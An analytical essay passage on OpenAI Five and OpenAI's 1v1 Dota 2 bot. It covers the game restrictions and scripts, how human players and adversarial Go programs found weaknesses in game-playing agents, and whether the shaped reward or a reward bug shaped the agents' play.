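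### The dispute over "real Dota"

The early restrictions drew the most criticism. Inverse wrote that OpenAI had "dumbed down the rules", and objected that a mirror match prevents players from picking heroes that complement one another. It saw the bans on wards, Roshan and various items as an even bigger reason to doubt that the system was ready for professional play. OpenAI conceded part of this in its June announcement, writing that the limit on heroes made the game very different from Dota at the highest level, and that wards and Roshan were central to professional play.

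By The International, OpenAI said it had removed the last major restriction separating its game from what most professionals consider "Real Dota". Critics still objected to the hero pool. After the OG match, The Register described the game as simpler and more restricted than the full one. The Tencent researchers called the limit of 17 heroes OpenAI Five's major limitation, because they consider the variety of heroes and teams the soul of the genre.

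Each hero changes which other heroes are worth picking and how both teams should play. Leaving out 100 of them removes whole strategies and the defenses against them. Irpan (2019) argued that OpenAI Five's discoveries might not apply to full Dota 2, which limited what human players could learn from them. He had hoped that an AI would explore the full hero pool and find strategies professionals had missed.

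The small pool also made it possible to pick heroes by calculation. Before a normal match, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a draft. OpenAI Five's network could estimate its chance of winning from the opening frames of a game, so OpenAI computed this estimate for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups of 17 heroes. A search program then chose the hero that gave the team the best estimated chance, assuming the opponent made the best possible replies.

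With all 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion match-ups, too many to calculate in advance. Irpan pointed out that this method would not work with the full pool and that OpenAI would need a system that learned to draft.

Exact calculation may have given OpenAI Five a considerable advantage in the draft. After the draft for the first Benchmark game, the system estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. In the first game against OG, its estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. These numbers come from a network trained in self-play, so they measure a line-up's strength when OpenAI Five plays both sides. Humans may use the same heroes differently, as they did with Riki in the OG match.

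But OpenAI Five did not depend on drafting to beat professionals. Some of its wins against Team Lithium and SG Esports came with preset line-ups, and two of those against SG Esports were mirror matches, in which both teams had the same heroes. Easier rules also don't explain why it lost in August 2018 and won in 2019. Apart from the removal of Lich, the recorded changes to the restrictions during that period brought the game closer to full Dota 2.

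Valve's *Gameplay update 7.23* later gave every player a courier automatically, making individual couriers part of ordinary Dota. These couriers were slower than before and could be killed, whereas those in OpenAI's early games in 2018 were invulnerable.

The critics are right that OpenAI Five never showed it could play the full game. It beat the world champions, OG, at a 17-hero version, in which their knowledge of the other 100 heroes was of little use. That version still had the long delays, hidden information and teamwork that made the reward difficult to design. But the match is weaker evidence about whether the same reward would have worked for every hero. Alchemist, for example, was not in the pool. He has an ability that earns him extra gold, so a fixed reward for each unit of gold might have suited him poorly.

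### What the scripts decided

Even in the 17-hero game, the policy did not make every decision. Berner and colleagues list four that scripts still handled in the final system:

| Decision | What the script did |
|---|---|
| Which abilities to improve | Followed a fixed order for each hero |
| Which items to buy | Kept a stock of consumable items, such as healing items, and bought the rest in a fixed order |
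| Which items to keep ready for use | Kept roughly the most valuable ones in the six active slots, and the others in a backpack |
| What the courier did | Followed hand-written rules for delivering items |

These scripts left movement, fighting and the use of items and abilities to the policy. At each step, other hand-written rules removed from its choices any actions that could not work, such as casting a spell that was still recharging or attacking with no valid target nearby.

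The purchasing script and the policy network exchanged some information. Human teams usually leave the buying of items that benefit everyone, such as wards, to the players who will end the game with the least wealth. The script followed this custom, using the network's predictions of how each hero's wealth would rank at the end. From December 2018, the network also received the next item on each hero's shopping list as an input, so the policy could take it into account.

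People at OpenAI originally wrote the item and ability orders for its scripted bot, and Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for Dota 2 guides and builds. To prepare the policy for opponents with different items, OpenAI randomly deleted items from the standard order during training and inserted others, sampled according to how often people bought them for that hero. Berner and colleagues say this was the only place where the system relied on data from human games.

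DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, relied more directly on human data for similar decisions. During training, its policy received statistics from human games, such as the order in which players constructed buildings.

Berner and colleagues say most of the scripts remained from early development, when the policy controlled only a small set of actions. OpenAI expanded that set over time. Every added action raised the level of play the agent could eventually reach, but it also took engineering work and risked making training go wrong. The researchers believe the agent could have become stronger without the scripts, but they left four in place because it was already superhuman.

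This differs from OpenAI's plan after The International, which listed removing the last scripts as one of three things the system needed. Eight months later, the system beat OG with the four scripts still running, so it evidently didn't need to learn to shop or steer the courier to win at that level. The experiments do not show how much the scripts helped, because OpenAI never reported a comparison with an agent that made all of these decisions itself.

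### Handing over buyback

Buyback shows why OpenAI was cautious about removing scripts. A player whose hero has died can pay gold to bring it back immediately. This can save a base under attack, but the player can't then spend that gold on items. A script made the decision until December 2018.

When OpenAI first gave the policy control of buyback, it did so in every game at once, and the policy used buyback less well than the script had. Since the same policy played both sides, every training game now had teammates and opponents who misused buyback. The policy began adapting the rest of its strategy to these games, and its overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues thought it would probably have recovered, but only after repeating a large amount of training.

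OpenAI therefore handed buyback from the script to the policy gradually, raising the share of games in which the policy controlled it from zero to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly. Most games remained normal while the policy was learning, so the agent had no reason to abandon strategies that already worked.

Some hand-written logic for buyback probably remained. Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy". Since scripts controlled most other spending, this was presumably a rule for keeping enough gold in reserve to buy a hero back.

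The agent's rating rose faster around the time of the handover, but this does not show that the policy was better than the script. OpenAI upgraded to a major new version of the game within a week, and its ratings are also biased toward later agents.

### Saving engineering work or preventing exploits

In June 2018, OpenAI said that most of these restrictions covered parts of the game it had not yet integrated. Berner and colleagues excluded items that control several units because letting the agent command those units would have added technical complexity. The remaining scripts were used because of cost, history and the risk of unstable training. OpenAI did not mention reward exploits in any of its explanations for the restrictions.

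In one of the June rules, OpenAI forbade using couriers to scout enemy territory or to stand in front of a hero and absorb attacks. Another restriction had made these exploits possible by making couriers invulnerable; they were not exploits of the reward. The rule probably mattered mainly for the human players, since a script already controlled OpenAI's own couriers.

The purchasing script may have accidentally prevented a reward exploit. This is an inference from the published rules, and OpenAI has never given it as a reason for the script. Heroes kept their reward for gold after spending it, which is one reason the guarantee of potential-based shaping did not apply. Dota 2 also lets players sell items back to the shop. If a hero buys an item for 1,000 gold and sells it for 500, it loses 500 gold overall, but it gains another 3 in reward if the training system counts the proceeds as new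 gold. An agent with full control of buying and selling could have learned to sell useful items for reward.

There are several reasons not to make too much of this. Berner and colleagues do not say whether money from sales counted as gold gained. If it did, OpenAI could have excluded that money with a small change to the reward, without scripting every purchase. An agent without items would also lose fights, towers and eventually the game, all of which would reduce its reward. The script came from OpenAI's hand-written bot, so convenience is enough to explain why OpenAI used it.

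The policy may also have had some influence over purchases, despite the script. Berner and colleagues mention a "Purchase" action, available when a hero stood near a shop, and the reward included a small bonus for spending gold without the courier. The simplest reading is that the script chose what to buy and the policy sometimes influenced when. If so, the policy still could not have chosen an item for its resale value.

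Buyback offers a limited test of how the policy handled spending under this reward. Buying back did not reduce the reward already received for gold, and it let a hero return early and start earning more at once. The drawback came later, when the hero lacked the gold for an item or another buyback, so the reward might have encouraged the policy to buy back too readily. Irpan noticed that OpenAI Five bought heroes back early in the game, but could not tell whether this was a valuable idea or just strange play. The policy did misuse buyback at first, which OpenAI attributes to the sudden handover, but OpenAI does not say whether the policy bought back too often or too rarely. After a gradual handover, the agent beat the world champions while making buyback decisions itself.

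## How people beat the 1v1 bot and OpenAI Five

In August 2017, during the week of The International, OpenAI's 1v1 bot won 26 of 27 games against five professionals and one former professional. OpenAI published the scores and each player's matchmaking rating, which Dota 2 uses to pair players of similar skill. At the time, 58% of players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

| Date | Opponent | Rating | Score (bot first) |
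|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The bot changed during the week, so these players did not all face the same opponent. The version that beat Dendi won 60% of its games against the version Sumail had played a day earlier. The three people who played the bot on Monday expected Sumail to work out how to beat it. He lost six games to Thursday's version and called it unbeatable, but he also played Wednesday's version, and OpenAI gives that score as 2–1, apparently in his favor. OpenAI still described the bot as undefeated over the past week against many top professionals, including Sumail, when it announced the Dendi match.

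### Pajkatt's wand and the bot's own bait

Pajkatt's win on Monday depended on an early magic wand. A wand stores a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view of its owner, who can use the charges to recover health and mana. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight, then healed himself with the wand and with faerie fires, cheap items that restore a little health. The bot had not learned to account for the extra health the wand gave him.

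OpenAI added Pajkatt's item build to its training whitelist, so the bot faced early wands in self-play and could learn how those fights usually ended.

On Thursday, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting its spells from where he couldn't see it, which kept his wand from gaining charges. The OpenAI team hadn't known that the game worked this way. The bot may have learned the trick after Monday's fix, when early wands appeared in its training games, but OpenAI doesn't say when the bot started using it.

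On Wednesday, OpenAI found that the bot had developed its own bait, which involved losing health in the first wave of creeps. If a human opponent didn't take the bait, the bot would have lost that health without gaining anything. OpenAI used Monday's version for the first wave until the bot had learned through further self-play to counter the bait.

Self-play could correct this problem because both the bait and the counter to it came up in the training games. No amount of self-play could have corrected the problem with the wand, because no build on the list included an early wand.

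### Three exploits from a thousand games

OpenAI also let people at The International try to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played over 1,000 games. OpenAI doesn't say how many people won, but it sorts the successful exploits into three types. A player wins a standard 1v1 match by killing the opponent twice or destroying their outer tower.

In one exploit, a player walked behind the bot's outer towers to the spot where its creeps appeared and lured away each new wave. Eventually, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map. With no enemy creeps in the lane, the player's own creeps gradually wore down the bot's tower.

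The exploit removed the friendly creeps that a hero needs to absorb a tower's shots while attacking it. Otherwise the bot should have been able to resist, because it was very good at killing creeps and would normally destroy an absent opponent's tower within ten minutes. OpenAI estimated that in a lane without an opponent, its best version could land about 97 of the 101 possible last hits in that time. OpenAI doesn't describe what the bot did while its own tower was falling.

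The bot was unlikely to discover this tactic through self-play. A copy that tried it would have had to run from a growing crowd of creeps for minutes, missing last hits and risking its health, before it saw any benefit. The bot therefore had little chance to learn a defense.

Another exploit relied on two cheap items. Orb of Venom slows any enemy its owner attacks, and Wind Lace increases its owner's speed. A player who had both was much faster than the bot at level 1 and could catch and kill it early. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot again. OpenAI varied heroes' speed in training, but the bot had probably not encountered this combination of items, and it stayed too close to be safe.

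The last of the three exploits took the most skill. It used Shadowraze, an ability of the hero Shadow Fiend that damages enemies in a small area at a fixed distance in front of him. On the day of the Dendi match, Irpan guessed that the bot could play only this hero, against an opponent also playing him. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession. If the copies of itself that the bot trained against rarely attacked like this so early in the game, it would have had little practice at dodging. But hitting a moving target with several razes in a row is also very good play, so this was the least exploit-like of the three.

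SirActionSlacks, an entertainer well known to Dota 2 fans, tried to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers, but the trick failed.

### Why OpenAI could not patch its way to 5v5

OpenAI expected it could fix the three exploits much as it had fixed Pajkatt's. For item builds, this meant adding the missing build to the whitelist. For creep pulling, it would presumably have meant training against some opponents that drag creeps around the map.

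OpenAI wrote that in 5v5 such issues "aren't exploits at all", and that the system would have to handle strange situations it had never seen. Drawing creeps away, or buying items for speed to get an early kill, is an ordinary choice for a team of five. There are also too many possible situations to list. If each of five opponents could use one of 30 item builds, the enemy team could have 24.3 million combinations of builds, before counting its heroes or tactics.

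For OpenAI Five, the team therefore relied on varying the training games broadly, although it still had to decide what to vary.

### The game the audience drafted

OpenAI Five first lost in public in the third game of the Benchmark in August 2018, after OpenAI let the audience choose the system's heroes. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that viewers picked them through chat on the streaming site Twitch, and that the humans won fairly easily. OpenAI reported that the system's estimated chance of winning rose from 2.9% before the start to 17% at one point, and that it lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

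If the first estimate was accurate, a copy of OpenAI Five with the audience's heroes would have lost about 97 of 100 games to another copy with the humans' heroes, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI Five played badly. Human experts might have done better with the audience's five heroes, which would suggest a gap in OpenAI Five's skills, but nobody tested this.

### Fissure, invisibility and vision

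OpenAI Five won the second game of the Benchmark, but the game exposed more specific weaknesses. One involved Earthshaker, a hero whose Fissure ability raises a ridge of rock that heroes can't walk through. According to PC Gamer, when a well-placed Fissure blocked the path of one of OpenAI Five's heroes, the hero stood still while the humans closed in, rather than looking for a way around.

Berner and colleagues also report that their agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure. This made Earthshaker weaker than other heroes in training games, and the drafting program gave him a low value. Because OpenAI Five trained against copies of itself that used Fissure badly, it had little practice escaping from a good one. A human who used Fissure well was therefore a new kind of opponent, even though the hero was familiar.

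The humans also used invisibility to escape fights with little resistance, and the system often placed its wards in useless places. OpenAI knew about both problems and told PC Gamer that it was working on them. It had banned invisibility items and wards until that summer, so the system had had little time to learn about either. The script that bought the system's items may also have contributed, because the policy could use items that reveal invisible heroes only if the script had bought them.

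Before the match, one of the human players, MoonMeander, had said that people could not beat the system on mechanical skill and would have to use fog, items and abilities in ways it didn't expect. According to Irpan, OG's captain, N0tail, similarly thought after his team's defeat in April 2019 that OpenAI Five had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision, meaning what each team can and can't see. He was sure OG would win at least one game out of five, and he believed the team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. OG never got to test this, but his comment suggests that OpenAI Five still had trouble with hidden information after eight more months of training.

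Humans beat OpenAI Five twice at The International in August 2018 without relying on any one trick. The Wire observed that the system's five heroes seemed reluctant to split up, which is a disadvantage on a map that takes a long time to cross. The games lasted 52 and 46 minutes, long enough for a human team to benefit from what OpenAI Five left uncollected elsewhere on the map.

### The Arena

OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat the 1v1 bot, but didn't know to what extent they could also beat OpenAI Five. To find out, it opened the system to the public for 78 hours in April 2019.

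Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams. This rate counts abandoned games as wins, because people often quit when they were losing and OpenAI Five never quit. Some teams left straight after a bad draft, before play had begun. Without the 3,140 abandoned games, 43% of the total, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Excluding them barely changes the win rate, but it shows that far fewer than 3,193 teams tested the system over a full game.

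According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. These figures suggest that skill mattered a great deal. Before the event, Irpan had predicted that someone would find a strategy the system couldn't handle, and that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

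The first half of his prediction may have been right, though. According to GamesBeat, one team won 10 games, nearly a quarter of all human victories. Humans won about one in every 98 completed games, so an average team would need nearly 1,000 games to win 10. Even playing 20-minute games without breaks, a team could have completed only 234. The team with 10 wins must have been much stronger than the average challenger, or have found a method that worked repeatedly, or both.

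GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. This figure overstates how often teams of their skill could beat OpenAI Five, because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had teamed up to catalogue every weakness in OpenAI Five, but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. His description is fair, and OpenAI Five was an improvement on the 1v1 bot, which players could beat with two cheap items and a well-timed chase. But his claim covers only easy exploits. Berner and colleagues report the Arena score but not how the 29 teams won, so readers can't tell from their report whether the winners relied on invisibility, Fissure or creep pulling, or simply played better.

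### Whether the reward was to blame

If these had been cases of specification gaming, the agents would have collected a lot of reward while losing. OpenAI's published reward weights for OpenAI Five, and its short description of the 1v1 bot's reward, show roughly how much reward the agent lost to each tactic.

| What people used | What it cost the agent by its own reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
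| Early magic wand | Health, a lost fight and the game | Item build missing from training |
| Orb of Venom and Wind Lace | Health and two deaths | Item build probably missing from training |
| Razes at level 1 | Health and a death | Skilled opponents, perhaps also an unfamiliar early attack |
| Creep pulling | The game | No training opponent did this |
| Fissure | Health, and often a death | Training opponents used it badly |
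| Invisibility | Kills it could have made | Little practice, perhaps missing items |
| Audience draft | The game | A line-up that was weak from the start |

In nearly every case, the agent lost things it was rewarded for protecting. Neither a reward only for winning nor a better-weighted shaped reward would have given the 1v1 bot any experience with early wands.

Creep pulling is the most doubtful case. Confusion is a likelier explanation than the reward for last hits, and OpenAI also explains the exploits in general that way. With its opponent away, the 1v1 bot could kill the arriving creeps unopposed, so it might have collected plenty of reward while its tower fell. But killing those creeps would also have protected the tower, so a bot that put too much weight on last hits should have defended rather well.

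The defeats at The International are harder to classify, because OpenAI Five's tendency to stay together was a habit of play rather than a response to an unusual situation. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced the system's style, so it may have contributed to the defeats. But the system later beat professionals, and then OG, with much the same list of rewarded events and much more training.

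### The same weakness in Go programs

Researchers have since studied this kind of failure more systematically in the board game Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program. The researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, rather than waiting for people to find a weakness. The adversary learned to surround and capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo failed to defend in time.

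*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the adversary wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. But the adversary is not a good Go player. *Human games*, a page on the same site, reports that Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it convincingly. A Go expert on the team also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and defeated several superhuman programs.

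These programs train mainly on the result of the game, without shaped rewards like OpenAI's for gold, kills and towers. Their failure supports the view that an agent can have a large blind spot even when its reward closely matches its designers' goal.

The Go research also supports OpenAI's doubts about fixing exploits one at a time. KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training games, much as OpenAI had added the wand to its whitelist. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers could still train new adversaries that used variations on the ring. One of them won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rate suggests that the extra training had made attacks harder, but a human would find all the new shapes easy to deal with. According to *Vision transformer*,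 another page on the project's site, a Go program that used a different type of neural network was also vulnerable to the original attack.

Training an adversary to find an agent's blind spots takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied game situations in which an agent makes mistakes, without training an opponent.

Berner and colleagues report no comparable search for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. Its Arena opponents had less than four days to find its flaws by hand, and they quit in about half of the games they lost. KataGo would also have won almost every game against the public before anyone knew about the ring. OpenAI Five could therefore have won 99% of its Arena games and still had a weakness that a trained adversary could have exploited in most games.

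## Training without the shaped reward, and errors within it

The Go programs learned mainly from the results of their games. OpenAI never trained its five-hero system that way at full scale, but it ran two smaller experiments in which an agent's reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

### Winning only, with one hero

In June 2018 OpenAI listed the 1v1 experiment among its surprising findings. The ordinary 1v1 bot also got rewards for events such as last hits and kills. Without those rewards, an agent trained about ten times more slowly and stalled somewhat midway, whereas the team's learning curves were usually smooth. The experiment used 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, and the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best 1v1 bot.

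These ratings are on the older 1v1 scale. A 70 on the 2019 scale would be well below OpenAI's hand-written bot, but on the 1v1 scale OpenAI equates it with a semi-professional player. According to OpenAI's 2017 account, its semi-professional tester was rated 7,500, above 99.99% of players. The shaped-reward bot narrowly beat this tester for the first time on 8 July 2017, five weeks before it beat Dendi. If OpenAI meant the same standard in both posts, an agent trained on winning alone reached about the same level as the shaped-reward bot had by that July. However, OpenAI reports no matches between this agent and people.

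The 20-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rewards, because OpenAI compared the agent with its best 1v1 bot, which had benefited from months of new features, better algorithms and larger scale. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the agent was still improving when the experiment ended, or whether it kept the separate creep-blocking model, which had its own reward.

The 1v1 game was also a favorable place to try this. Irpan guessed in 2017 that it depends mostly on fine control of a single character, which he thought reinforcement learning could plausibly handle. He expected large-scale strategy to be the hard part. 1v1 matches are also short. At OpenAI Five's rate of action, a ten-minute match would contain about 4,500 decisions by one hero, compared with about 100,000 across five heroes in a full game.

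Readers of the June post disagreed in a Reddit thread about what the result meant for the five-hero game. The writer Gwern took it as a sign that the shaped reward might not be particularly necessary. He thought it made sense for OpenAI to leave simplifications to the end, given the cost of training, as DeepMind had done with its Go programs. Another user suspected that the five-hero game would be intractable without the shaped reward.

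### Winning only, with five heroes

Berner and colleagues later ran a small-scale ablation with all the intermediate rewards switched off, and the agent reached a rating of 155. On their scale, a lead of 8.3 points means an 80% win rate. Counting each 8.3 points as one step, the agent was roughly six steps above the hand-written bot, which they rated at 100 in one place and about 105 in another, and twelve steps below the version that beat OG.

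| | 1v1 experiment | 5v5 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with winning as the only reward | 70 (1v1 scale) | 155 (2019 scale) |
| Rating of OpenAI's best bot or champion version | 90 | 254 |
| Cost in speed | About ten times slower | "A large penalty", with no figure |
| Horizon | Not given | One hour, against 180 seconds for the shaped-reward agent |

An agent that started from random play, with no reward for gold, kills or towers, learned to beat the hand-written bot consistently, so the user who expected failure was wrong, at least about the early part of training. After watching its games, Berner and colleagues thought it played less effectively than the shaped-reward agent at the beginning of a game but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

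The agent could learn without the shaped reward partly because every completed game of self-play has a winner. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles might never have reached its goal by accident. Two teams of beginners in Dota 2 may play terribly, but one eventually destroys the other's Ancient, and training can start from whatever that team did slightly better.

The agent also had help that did not come from the reward, such as scripts that bought its items. But it lacked the clearer individual rewards that helped OpenAI's other agents early in training, because all five heroes receive the reward for winning in full, regardless of team spirit.

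### Learning the opening from the result

The weak opening and stronger endgame fit the way the training system handled long games. The machines running the games sent data for training in segments of 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of play, without waiting for a game to finish. A 45-minute game contains about 80 segments, and when winning is the only reward, all but the last contain no reward.

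Even within the last segment, the result directly affects the credit given to only the most recent actions. OpenAI's method compares what happened with what the network predicted and credits the difference to earlier actions, with a weight that falls by about 5% for each decision further back. An action taken ten seconds before the end gets about 2% of the credit for an unexpected win.

The network can learn about anything earlier only through its own estimate of future reward. It first learns that some positions near the end, such as five healthy heroes beside a damaged Ancient, usually lead to a win. Once it rates those positions highly, reaching one is a better result than it predicted, and training reinforces the actions that led there. The network then learns to value the positions before those, and so on back toward the opening. With the shaped reward, almost every segment contains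 gold, damage or a last hit, so the agent can learn from the opening without waiting for accurate estimates to spread back from the end of the game.

Berner and colleagues had evidence that information could travel backward like this. They trained a separate part of the network to predict the winner. For any segment that ended before the game did, they used the network's own prediction at the end of the segment as the correct answer. The predictions became reasonably accurate and well calibrated. An early version of Rerun could already identify roughly which situations favored which side in the first game against OG.

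The agent's weak opening is what one would expect if knowledge of how to win had not yet spread all the way back to the start of the game. They don't offer this explanation, though, and a less skilled agent may simply play openings badly.

### What the extra rewards bought

Both experiments suggest that the shaped reward saved a great deal of time, but they also show that an agent can learn Dota 2 to a fair level from match results alone. One sentence in the main text of the 2019 report therefore looks too strong. Berner and colleagues write that the additional signals were "important for successful training" and refer readers to an appendix, but the appendix shows that the agent still learned without them, though much more slowly.

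The two statements are compatible if "successful" means beating professionals with the time and money OpenAI had. Rerun took about two months to train. If it had learned at a tenth of the speed, as the 1v1 agent did, it would have needed about 20 months and twice the computation that OpenAI Five had used by the time it beat OG. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the slowdown in the five-hero game was tenfold or whether it would have stayed constant.

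It is unclear whether full-scale training on results alone would have reached the champions' level. The 5v5 experiment was small, and an agent that learns from one result per game has to average over many games. Full-scale training, with batches at least eight times larger in the usual comparison, would have helped with that. Berner and colleagues found that larger batches sped up learning even for the shaped-reward agent, and more so at higher ratings. However, a skill that decides only one game in a hundred is very hard to learn from results, and play at the champions' level presumably depends on many such skills. Progress also stalled in the 1v1 experiment. A team might well give up during a plateau on a run that uses millions of decisions per second, and OpenAI had a habit of changing settings when progress slowed.

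No full-scale run without the extra rewards exists to settle this.

Some of the slowdown could have come from the longer horizon alone, since the two agents differed in more than their rewards. OpenAI had to lengthen the horizon because at 180 seconds, a win at the end of a 45-minute game is worth less than a millionth of its full value when discounted to the start. At one hour, it is worth about 45%. But a long horizon makes learning noisier, since the credit for each action depends on more of what happens afterwards, and Berner and colleagues did not expect beginners to plan far ahead anyway.

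Training a third agent with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon would have helped separate the effect of the reward from that of the horizon, but Berner and colleagues don't report one. The distinction matters less in practice, because anyone who removes the intermediate rewards in a game this long also has to lengthen the horizon.

The long horizon also brought the agent's goal closer to winning. Discounting still made a win ten minutes later worth about 16% less than a win now, so the objective mildly favored quick wins and slow defeats. With a 180-second horizon, the same delay would have reduced the win's value by 96%.

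Chance probably explains little of the difference. Ratings in OpenAI's repeated small-scale runs differed by only about 2 points, and shaped-reward agents passed a rating of 175 in other ablations. But agents that learn only from results may vary more.

The experiments also compare only the full list of rewards with a reward for winning alone. They don't test a shorter list or different weights on the same list. The most useful missing experiment might be one that starts with the shaped reward and gradually removes it. OpenAI raised team spirit and the horizon in stages during training, and it could have lowered the intermediate rewards toward zero the same way. That might have kept most of the early learning speed while leaving the finished agent with winning as its only goal. Berner and colleagues call the costs and benefits of sparse rewards an interesting direction for future work.

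### The penalty for reaching level 25

For part of 2018, OpenAI trained with a bug in its shaped reward that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. Reaching that level makes a hero stronger, so the bug penalized something that helps a team win.

According to OpenAI, the code that defeated amateur players contained this bug. The 6 June version won all its games against three teams, one of OpenAI employees, one of strong players from the audience and one of Valve employees. It also won two of its first three games against an amateur team around the 93rd percentile, and two of its first three against a semi-professional team around the 99th. Each of these last two teams practiced together, and OpenAI had expected to lose soundly.

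OpenAI then trained a corrected version and published a chart comparing the two runs. According to Gwern's description of the chart, the corrected version learned faster. But OpenAI had fixed a number of bugs at once, including rare crashes during training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the penalty.

Jsevillamol, in *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, saw the episode as a possible counterexample to the idea that goals are brittle and that optimization amplifies small errors in them. He called it "hardly conclusive" and suggested experiments that deliberately distort a reward to see how much distortion it takes before the agent's behavior breaks down. OpenAI had in effect done this once by accident, but did not measure the result separately.

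This bug might have done little harm, for several reasons that OpenAI hasn't discussed. Heroes normally reach level 25 late, and many games end before they do. The four matches OpenAI played on 6 June lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. The 2018 version of the reward also scaled down all rewards and penalties as the game went on, so a penalty at minute 40 counted for only 13% of its nominal size. Subtracting the enemy team's average reward would also have cancelled the penalty if all ten heroes reached level 25.

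Before that point, the penalty would have fallen mainly on the team that was ahead, since its heroes gain levels faster. That team could avoid it by no longer collecting experience, which would be bad play, or by destroying the Ancient before anyone reached level 25, which is what OpenAI wanted anyway. The bug may therefore have encouraged fast wins, but it could also have made the agent worse at long games. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone saw heroes avoiding experience.

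A mistake of the same size in the reward for last hits would probably have done much more harm. Heroes land last hits from the first minutes of every game, and an agent that learned to avoid them would have fallen behind at once. The level-25 bug shows only that one wrong reward, rarely triggered and used alongside about twenty sensible ones, did not stop the agent from reaching a good amateur standard. Such an error might have mattered more by the time OpenAI Five played professionals, whose games against it in August lasted up to 52 minutes.

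Bugs like this are also easy to miss in self-play. Both teams suffer from the same mistake, so the games remain even and the agent still improves. OpenAI commented that an agent can beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs".

### A better agent with the same reward

The level-25 bug was a known error in the reward, but OpenAI couldn't say how it affected the agent's play. With the 128 leftover parameters from the team spirit experiment, Berner and colleagues measured an improvement in play that hardly showed up in the reward, which had no known bug in that case.

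While OpenAI was drawing team spirit at random, the network looked up each game's value in a table with four rows of 128 learned numbers. After OpenAI fixed the value, the network used the same row in every game, so the row gave no information about the game.

They did not give it any extra ability either. The next layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a set of weights W and adds a constant B, called a bias. If g is the real information about the game and E is the fixed row of numbers, the layer computes

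W[g, E] + B.

Since E never changes, its contribution to the result is constant, so one could remove E and add that contribution to B. OpenAI knew this and was comfortable leaving the row in place.

Yet after a team member replaced all 128 numbers with zeros, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. On the 2019 scale, that is a gain of a little over one TrueSkill point, less than the usual difference between two identical small-scale runs. But direct play between the two agents is a much more sensitive test than comparing ratings. About 400 games are enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even one with reasonable confidence, though Berner and colleagues don't say how many they ran.

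It is strange that such a crude change helped, because a random change to a trained network should almost always make it worse. The team tried moving the same 128 numbers in other random directions, and the agent got worse every time. Berner and colleagues do not know why zero was special.

Training may have missed the improvement because the altered agent's shaped reward was about the same as the original agent's. Training adjusts parameters to increase the reward, so it does not favor a change that leaves the reward the same, even if the agent would win more games.

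Winning is one of the rewards, so the improvement should have added to the agent's reward. A win gives each hero +5 and a loss −5, so raising the chance of winning from 50% to 55% adds 0.5 to a hero's expected reward at the end of the game, about as much as 230 gold at minute 20. The agent may have earned slightly less from gold, fights and towers, which cancelled this out. In that case the shaped reward was discouraging a better way to play. Or the other rewards may not have changed, and the 0.5 was too small to notice among them. Berner and colleagues give no breakdown that would show which happened. They also don't say how they measured the reward, which matters because the corrected rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero in any game.

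OpenAI had two nearly identical agents, and the better one did not get noticeably more shaped reward. This is the most direct evidence that the shaped reward did not fully match winning. The earlier calculations that point to a mismatch, such as the one showing an incentive to delay a win for more gold, depend on the published weights and on invented situations.

It is still a small piece of evidence. OpenAI offers its explanation as a belief and reports no follow-up test, such as continuing to train the agent on winning alone to see whether those numbers moved toward zero. Training may have missed the improvement for some other reason, perhaps because of noise. It is also not known whether the altered agent was stronger in general or only against the unmodified version. And one accidental discovery is not enough to tell how many other improvements training had missed among the network's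 159 million parameters.

OpenAI could have looked for errors in the shaped reward by searching for moments when a hero's actions brought in reward while the network's predicted chance of winning fell. This would have been a good check because the prediction, unlike the reward, depended only on who won. Berner and colleagues used the predictions to choose heroes and to analyze the first game against OG, but they report no comparison with the reward.

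### Reward and style of play

If the shaped reward differs from winning, the difference could also show in how an agent plays. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's playing style, but they say the style is hard to analyze rigorously and describe it only broadly, based on human players' comments.

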